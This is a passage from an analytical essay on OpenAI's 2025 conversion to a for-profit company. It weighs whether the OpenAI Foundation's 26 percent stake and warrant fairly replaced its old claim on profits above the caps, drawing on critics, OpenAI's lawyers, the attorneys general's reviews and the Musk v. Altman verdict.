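The best clue to the warrant's size is the Foundation's tax filing for 2025, which The New York Times obtained. According to the newspaper's figures, quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026), the Foundation held about $140.2 billion in shares and about $26.8 billion in rights to shares on 31 December 2025. If the shares were still 26 percent of the company, the filing implies a value of about $539 billion for OpenAI.

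The rights are probably the warrant, since OpenAI has announced no others. If so, the Black-Scholes formula, the standard method for pricing options, gives a rough estimate of how many shares they cover. With interest at 4 percent and a share price that typically swings by 40 to 60 percent a year, a 15-year right to buy a share at ten times today's price is worth 20 to 50 percent of today's price. To be worth $26.8 billion, the rights would have to cover new shares equal to between 10 and 25 percent of the company.

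If OpenAI were worth $10 trillion in 2040, a warrant of that size would make the Foundation about $340 billion to $740 billion richer, after subtracting the price of the new shares and the dilution of its old ones. That is 5 to 11 percent of the $6.9 trillion it gave up. The estimate assumes an ordinary warrant and would be higher if the secret formula is more generous.

The rise in the Foundation's listed assets overstates its gain from the conversion. Its assets went from $14.7 million at the start of 2025 to $167 billion at the end, which made it the largest charity in the United States. But the starting figure, from OpenAI's filing for 2024, left out nearly all the value of the nonprofit's residual claim, even though the filing disclosed that it held an interest in the operating companies. Investors valued the company at $157 billion, and a claim on everything above its profit caps was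 certainly worth more than $14.7 million.

When the conversion closed, Taylor announced that the Foundation would initially commit $25 billion to health research and technical work on making society resilient to AI. The old claim could not have paid for that yet, because OpenAI was still losing nearly $7 billion a quarter in early 2026. The Foundation granted about $41 million in 2025.

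## Whether the gains were taken from the charity

Investors and staff gained most in the futures where the Foundation lost most. Critics of the conversion go further and say that private holders took money belonging to the charity. Zvi (the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz) calls it theft, and thinks only the break-up of the Soviet Union may have involved a larger one. Garrison Lovely in Obsolete and The Midas Project, a watchdog nonprofit, make a similar case in milder words. Put together, their argument runs like this:

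1. The nonprofit's right to everything above the caps was charitable property.
2. Lifting the caps gave part of that right to investors and staff.
3. The shares the nonprofit received were worth less than what it gave up.
4. So the holders' gain was the charity's loss.

The strongest version of the argument that the gains were taken from the charity relies on OpenAI's own promises. Greg Brockman wrote in 2019 that if OpenAI succeeded, "all but a fraction" of the value it created would go back to the world. The Midas Project argues that the public already owned this value, so the charity's acceptance of a 26 percent stake and a warrant of unknown size meant "humanity voluntarily surrendering tens or hundreds of billions of dollars". The argument doesn't require OpenAI to succeed, because a right to most of an enormous fortune is worth a lot even when the fortune is unlikely.

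### What belonged to the charity

OpenAI accepts most of the first premise. In April 2025 a group of nonprofits, labor leaders and foundations petitioned California's attorney general to step in. OpenAI's lawyers replied in their *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025) that the nonprofit's charitable assets were "principally, its capped and residual equity stakes" in the for-profit arm, and that nobody had diverted those assets to private use. That was a fair answer in May 2025, but the nonprofit exchanged those assets five months later.

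Some people think the charity owned much more. According to the judge's January 2026 order in *Musk v. Altman*, the nonprofit had moved all its employees and "substantially all" of its intellectual property into the for-profit arm. Rose Chan Loui, the UCLA nonprofit law expert, described the most aggressive position in *Profit or Purpose?* (2025), an episode of the University of Chicago podcast Capitalisn't. It holds that everything OpenAI went on to produce came from what the charity had put in. She said she found it hard to tell where the charitable assets ended. Luigi Zingales, an economist who co-hosts the podcast, suggested that the charity should get all of OpenAI's existing value and at least a fraction of any value that new investment added.

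That seems too generous to the charity. Investors had put in billions of dollars, and staff had worked for years, on terms the nonprofit's board had agreed to. The nonprofit also received a capped stake for the assets it moved in 2019, on top of its residual claim, and OpenAI's lawyers say an independent valuation set the amount. Unless the 2019 deal was unfair, the charity owned only those two claims in 2025.

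California has dealt with a similar problem before. In the 1990s it required nonprofit health insurers to set aside their charitable assets permanently for the public before becoming for-profit companies, which created independent institutions such as the California Endowment, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Why the $130 Billion OpenAI Foundation Has Other Nonprofits on Edge* (2026). OpenAI's lawyers answered that those cases depended on a statute about health facilities, and that OpenAI's nonprofit wasn't converting because it would keep control. They may well be right about the statute. But Astral Codex Ten describes a ban on charities selling their assets for less than they are worth, and that ban isn't limited to hospitals and insurers.

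### Whether the caps were too high to matter

If OpenAI was never going to reach the caps, the charity lost nothing by giving up its claim to profits above them. Amy Hood of Microsoft doubted in 2019 that the caps had much effect, and Zingales called a return of 100 times "almost infinite". Chan Loui recalled thinking, when she first heard about the cap, that the nonprofit would never get any money.

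Lovely replies that spending political capital to remove the cap made sense only if investors saw a real chance of reaching it. Chan Loui similarly said that people who care about a 100-times cap must think they can make far more than a trillion dollars.

This is good evidence about what investors believed, but they had reasons besides the caps to dislike the old structure. The newest investors may have ranked behind $275 billion of older claims, and all investors would find ordinary stock easier to sell. OpenAI's lawyers complained that the structure didn't offer "traditional and easy-to-understand equity interests". In an Obsolete article from May 2025, Lovely says he finds it hard to imagine that complexity bothered investors more than the caps did. He may be right, but he is guessing at their motives.

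Regardless of anyone's motives, the nonprofit's claim was worth about as much as the caps were expected to cost investors and staff. So the caps can't have been a heavy financial burden on them and also nearly worthless to the charity. A defender of the conversion can still say that investors hated the complexity, but that is a reason to simplify the structure and pay the charity the full value of its claim.

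The rise in OpenAI's price has also weakened the claim that the caps were too high. At the November 2026 price, the shares Microsoft got in the conversion are worth far more than its old cap, even after two annual increases in that cap.

### Altman's reason for ending the caps

In his May 2025 letter to employees, Altman justified ending the caps by saying there would be "many great AGI companies" instead of a single dominant one. He didn't explain why the number of companies should matter, and the reason affects whether the gains were taken from the charity.

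He may have meant that competition would keep any one company from making enormous profits. Lovely's question about caps that never bind applies here too. Smaller expected profits would lower the fair price of the nonprofit's claim, but they wouldn't justify abolishing the claim.

Having many winners also lowers the value of the charity's claim less than one might think. Suppose AGI will earn its makers $10 trillion in total, five companies are equally well placed, and OpenAI's caps add up to $500 billion.

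| What happens | OpenAI's payout | Average value of the nonprofit's old claim |
|---|---|---|
| One company takes everything | One chance in five of $10 trillion | $1.9 trillion |
| Five companies share equally | $2 trillion for certain | $1.5 trillion |
| Five companies share, and competition cuts total profits to $2.5 trillion | $500 billion for certain | Nothing |

Sharing the market reduces the value of the charity's claim by about a fifth. The claim becomes worthless only if competition also destroys most of the profits, which could happen, but then lifting the caps has no value to investors either.

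Altman may instead have been thinking about fairness. He had once said that if OpenAI captured all future value, it was "for sure not okay for one group of investors to have" it. If several companies succeeded, no single group would have it all. But the money would still go to shareholders, whereas the old caps would have sent much of OpenAI's part to a charity.

The most persuasive reading is that OpenAI had to compete for money and staff with companies that offered ordinary stock. Its lawyers made this argument to California, pointing out that Musk's xAI had raised more than $12 billion and Meta planned to spend as much as $65 billion on AI that year and Google $75 billion. The argument supports giving uncapped shares to new investors and employees, but it much less clearly supports lifting the caps on claims that people already held.

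### Whether the caps hindered fundraising

OpenAI's lawyers told California that many potential investors had declined to join recent funding rounds because of the company's structure, and that the investments it did secure depended on changing that structure soon. If the lawyers were right, keeping the caps might have left the nonprofit with a claim on the profits of a company that had fallen behind. In that case, the nonprofit would be better off with a smaller share of a more valuable company.

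Astral Codex Ten uses OpenAI's earlier plan to show how a nonprofit can give up part of a company and still gain. Suppose a company is worth $30 billion under an awkward nonprofit structure and $100 billion without it. If a nonprofit owns the whole company and exchanges it for 40 percent of the new shares, its stake rises from $30 billion to $40 billion, and the other shareholders gain too.

How much more valuable did the conversion have to make OpenAI for the charity to come out even? Let *r* be the fraction of an unconverted OpenAI's value that belonged to the nonprofit, *V*₀ the value of that unconverted company, and *V*₁ its value after the conversion. The charity is no worse off if

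0.26 × *V*₁ ≥ *r* × *V*₀

so *V*₁/*V*₀ must be at least *r*/0.26.

| The nonprofit's old share of the value | Rise in OpenAI's value needed |
|---|---|
| 26% | None |
| 40% | 54% |
| 51% | 96% |
| 76% | 192% |

The correct value of *r* is the fraction for an OpenAI that never converted. If that company had struggled for money, it would rarely have paid out more than the caps, and *r* might have been small. This is the best reply to the critics because it shows that the fourth premise doesn't follow from the third, since the holders can gain a great deal from a conversion without the charity losing anything.

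It is unclear how much the conversion helped OpenAI raise money. Zingales argued beforehand that a cap of 100 times "does not really constrain its ability to raise funds", and that the real aim was to escape the duty to benefit humanity. Chan Loui agreed that OpenAI had been raising "tons of money" under the cap. But the 100-times cap applied only to the 2019 investors. Microsoft accepted a cap of 6 times in 2021 and 2023, which left it much less to gain. The large rounds of October 2024 and 2025 don't support Zingales's argument either, because those investors expected a conversion and had written it into their terms.

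The better evidence for his view comes from 2023. OpenAI raised $10 billion from Microsoft that January and about $300 million from venture capital firms in April, and there is no sign that it promised any of them a conversion. Altman had told Microsoft in February 2022 that he planned to restructure, according to the January order, but the caps still don't seem to have been a serious obstacle in 2023. By 2025 OpenAI was trying to raise four times as much in a single round, and SoftBank's contract let it hold back a large part of the money if the old structure stayed. The lawyers' letter is probably right on this point, although it names no investor who refused and was meant to persuade a regulator.

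Zvi makes a different objection, which is harder to answer. He accepts that new investors may have needed uncapped shares, but he sees no reason to lift the caps on investments OpenAI had already received. His objection applies to most of the shares that didn't go to the Foundation. Of that 74 percent, the newest investors got about 17 points and the pool for future staff awards got 10. The other 47 points or so went to Microsoft, the first backers and staff who already held units, whose money and past work OpenAI already had.

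OpenAI did need Microsoft's consent, since Microsoft could veto the conversion. The new investors also needed older holders to give up their place in the payment order, and those holders would want something in return. Zvi allows that someone could argue this, though he says OpenAI had put itself in that position. Microsoft's veto can't explain why OpenAI also had to lift the caps for the 2019 backers and former employees, who aren't known to have had a veto.

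OpenAI could in principle have created another class of stock for the old holders, with payouts that passed to the Foundation once they reached the cap. A single kind of stock is simpler for everyone and easier to list on an exchange, but OpenAI Group already has more than one class. Under the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), the Foundation holds Class N shares, which give it the power to appoint directors.

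Zvi also dismisses the danger that the October 2024 investors would demand their money back. They had bought at a valuation under $200 billion, and buyers were now paying prices that valued the company at $500 billion. Their $6.6 billion stake had grown to roughly $18 billion, while a refund with interest would have been about $7.8 billion. They would have preferred the refund only if a failed conversion cut the value of their stake by more than half. Such a fall is more plausible than Zvi suggests, because buyers at the $500 billion valuation were assuming that the conversion would happen.

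### Whether the charity got full value

Zvi puts the charity's loss at more than $250 billion and thinks there is a plausible case for over $500 billion, but he leaves the full calculation to others.

| Value of OpenAI | Foundation's 26% | Old claim needed for a $250 billion loss | Old claim needed for a $500 billion loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| $500 billion | $130 billion | $380 billion, 76% of the company | $630 billion, more than the whole company |
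| $1 trillion | $260 billion | $510 billion, 51% | $760 billion, 76% |

Zvi's larger figure is impossible at OpenAI's October 2025 valuation of $500 billion. He at first believed that this valuation left out the nonprofit's share, and later corrected the mistake. His estimates make more sense at $1 trillion, the value at which he expected OpenAI might list its shares. At that value, his lower figure is right only if the old claim was worth about half the company. That is plausible if the caps were fixed and much of OpenAI's value came from a chance of enormous profits, but much less plausible if every cap was rising by 20 percent a year. The third premise therefore remains unproven, though the critics have a reasonable case.

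The nonprofit's control over OpenAI makes it harder to work out what it was owed. Lovely reports that Zvi thinks control alone should have entitled the nonprofit to between 20 and 40 percent of the new company. But the nonprofit kept the power to appoint and remove directors, so at most it should be paid for whatever control it lost. Zvi is reasonably happy with the new terms on control.

Musk's February 2025 bid of $97.4 billion for the nonprofit's assets does little to settle what the nonprofit's financial claim on OpenAI was worth, even if the bid is taken at face value. Zingales called the offer genius because it set a minimum price, while OpenAI's lawyers called it a sham by a competitor. It came to 62 percent of OpenAI's most recent valuation, $157 billion, or 37 percent of the $260 billion that SoftBank agreed to the next month. But Musk's money would also have bought control, which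 Zvi puts at 20 to 40 percent of the company's value. Subtracting that leaves the financial claim worth anywhere from nothing to 42 percent of the company.

Aidan McLaughlin, who works at OpenAI, defended the outcome by noting that the nonprofit's stake was worth only slightly less than all of Anthropic. He also compared OpenAI's structure to that of the clothing company Patagonia and the petition site Change.org. Zvi replied that one nonprofit holds 98 percent of Patagonia's shares and another owns all of Change.org. The size of the stake doesn't show whether the exchange was fair, because $130 billion would be a bad price for something worth $300 billion.

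A better defense is that the charity can use its shares sooner. OpenAI's lawyers promised "more immediate access to capital", and Taylor stressed that the resources would be available before AGI. The charity is supposed to make AGI go well, and safety research is of little use if it comes too late, so a smaller sum now might do more for the mission than a larger one in 2040.

On the other hand, the caps were meant to share out the wealth if OpenAI succeeded on an enormous scale. Astral Codex Ten describes a scenario in which OpenAI ends up with all the money in the world, and the percentage held by a charity could decide how much is available for something like a basic income. The old claim would have been worth most in that case. Which use of the money matters more depends on what the charity is for, not on a fair market price.

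The Foundation has been slow to spend the money it gained early access to. It is legally a public charity, so it doesn't have to pay out 5 percent of its assets each year as most large foundations do. On $130 billion, that would be $6.5 billion. In December 2025 the Foundation announced $40.5 million in grants to more than 200 nonprofits, which Don Howard, who runs the James Irvine Foundation, called "an embarrassingly small amount" given OpenAI's resources. The announcement came only two months after the conversion, when most of the Foundation's wealth was in shares of a private company. But if the Foundation accepted less in order to have the money earlier, that makes sense only if it also spends the money sooner.

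### The board's approval

OpenAI's board approved the conversion unanimously, according to Zvi. Altman had written in May 2025 that the nonprofit would get a stake "in an amount supported by independent financial advisors". Nobody has published the advisers' valuation, so outsiders can't check which caps they counted, whether they included the annual increases, or how likely they thought enormous profits were. Depending on those choices, the nonprofit's old claim could be valued at most of the company or almost none of it.

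Critics have also questioned the board's independence. Orson Aguilar, a leader of a coalition of nonprofits that monitors OpenAI, asked whether the Foundation was "just a drawer on Sam Altman's desk". Lovely cites research by The Midas Project and the Tech Oversight Project, which found that Bret Taylor, Adebayo Ogunlesi and Adam D'Angelo run businesses that are customers of OpenAI or could benefit from its commercial activity. Counting Altman as well, he concludes that half of the new corporation's eight directors plausibly don't qualify as independent. The same people initially ran both the charity and the company, except for Zico Kolter, who serves only on the nonprofit's board.

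None of this shows that a director profited from a low price, and Altman received no shares in the exchange. But the board's unanimous vote is weak evidence that the price was fair, because a board that never intended to challenge management would probably have voted unanimously too.

### What the attorneys general decided

The attorneys general of Delaware and California could have gone to court to stop the conversion. Delaware's Kathy Jennings began her review in October 2024 and hired the investment bank Moelis as an independent financial adviser. One of her three stated aims was to ensure that the nonprofit was treated fairly, including financially. On the day of the conversion she issued a statement of no objection, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025).

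Her published conditions cover control, safety and the nonprofit's access to OpenAI's technology and staff. For example, directors of the new corporation must consider only the mission when deciding safety and security questions, and a committee of the nonprofit can halt the release of a model. None of the conditions sets a minimum stake or keeps any part of the caps, and her office published no valuation.

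Jennings's decision not to object is still the best official evidence that the price was defensible. She had her own adviser, access to documents that the critics never saw, and a legal duty to represent the charity's beneficiaries, in this case all of humanity. But her decision doesn't amount to a finding that the charity received full value.

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, committed himself even less. In his agreement with OpenAI, he promised not to object to the deal, relying "expressly and solely" on what OpenAI had told him, including that the deal is "fair or reasonable from a financial point of view" to the nonprofit. He reserved all his rights, and he isn't bound by his promise if OpenAI left out important facts. The agreement also doesn't affect other lawsuits.

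Lovely raises a more basic objection. After talking with legal experts, he concluded that the law allowed the restructuring only if OpenAI could show that it would advance the mission better than the existing structure. Neither attorney general published a finding on that. He suspects that politics decided the matter, since both are elected and OpenAI is very powerful and has many lobbyists with close ties to California politics. Altman said he had told Bonta that OpenAI would not threaten to leave the state if sued, but Lovely notes that executives had told The Wall Street Journal it might leave. The agreement with Bonta requires OpenAI to keep its headquarters in California, subject to its directors' duties, and to give him 21 days' notice before consenting to a move. This makes the political explanation plausible but doesn't prove it. Officials might also have let the deal through because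 they had won real concessions on control and didn't want to risk them in court.

### What the courts decided

Musk's lawsuit was the other possible test, but the court never reached the question of value. In January 2026 Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers sent his claims of fraud and breach of charitable trust to trial but rejected his claim that Microsoft had been unjustly enriched. According to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI, Microsoft Lose Last Chance to Avoid Trial With Musk* (2026), she held that Musk would have needed at least a "quasi-contractual relationship" with Microsoft, and that he had cited no evidence that it was unjust for Microsoft to keep any benefit. At the hearing a week earlier, she had said there was no evidence that Microsoft received a benefit from Musk, according to Swift's *Musk claims against OpenAI over for-profit conversion going to trial* (2026).

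That ruling was only about whether Microsoft had unjustly benefited at Musk's expense, so it doesn't establish that Microsoft's gain from the conversion was fair. The Foundation had far more to lose from the exchange than Musk, who had donated $38 million years earlier, but it wasn't suing. As The Volokh Conspiracy's *Opinion Allowing Elon Musk's Claims Against OpenAI to Go Forward* (2026) explains, Musk could still seek unjust enrichment as a remedy if he proved that Microsoft had helped OpenAI breach its duties.

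Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI did not resolve whether the gains were taken from the charity. On 18 May 2026, after three weeks of testimony and about two hours of deliberation, nine jurors found that he had missed the three-year deadline for suing. The jury was advisory, but the judge accepted its verdict, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). She also dismissed the claim that Microsoft had aided a breach, according to Dechert (2026), the law firm that represented Microsoft.

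OpenAI, Altman and Brockman were "not liable", as Dechert describes the verdict, only in the sense that Musk sued too late. The verdict form shows that the jurors answered only questions about the deadline, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk appeals $134 billion OpenAI loss, calls verdict a calendar technicality* (2026). In *Elon Musk sued OpenAI and lost*, law professors Murray and Andhov (2026) say the verdict was about timing, not purpose. They also think the case shows how hard it is to rely on private individuals to enforce the rules for nonprofits.

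Musk's side draws the opposite conclusion, but the jury never considered the accusation, so its verdict supports neither side. Musk wrote that Altman and Brockman had undoubtedly enriched themselves by stealing a charity and that "The only question is WHEN they did it!" His lawyer, Steven Molo, said the evidence of a breach was strong and compared OpenAI to a museum whose gift shop takes over and sells the Picassos, according to the Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission*.

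Musk said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, to avoid "a precedent to loot charities", according to the Washington Examiner's *Musk vows to appeal after losing case against OpenAI*. Fortune's *Jury rules against Elon Musk in suit against OpenAI* (2026) reports that the judge suggested he would find an appeal difficult. No appeals court appears to have ruled by early December 2026. Murray and Andhov expect an appeal to be limited to the question of when Musk should have realized that OpenAI had changed.

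Even a successful appeal by Musk might not settle whether the charity received a fair price. He sued in August 2024, more than a year before the nonprofit exchanged its claim for shares, and his case was mostly about what OpenAI did between 2017 and 2023. He lost because he missed the deadline for suing over that conduct, which doesn't rule out a challenge to the exchange. If the same three-year limit applied, somebody with the right to sue would have until about October 2028. The attorneys general are the obvious candidates, but they would first have to explain why they didn't object in 2025.
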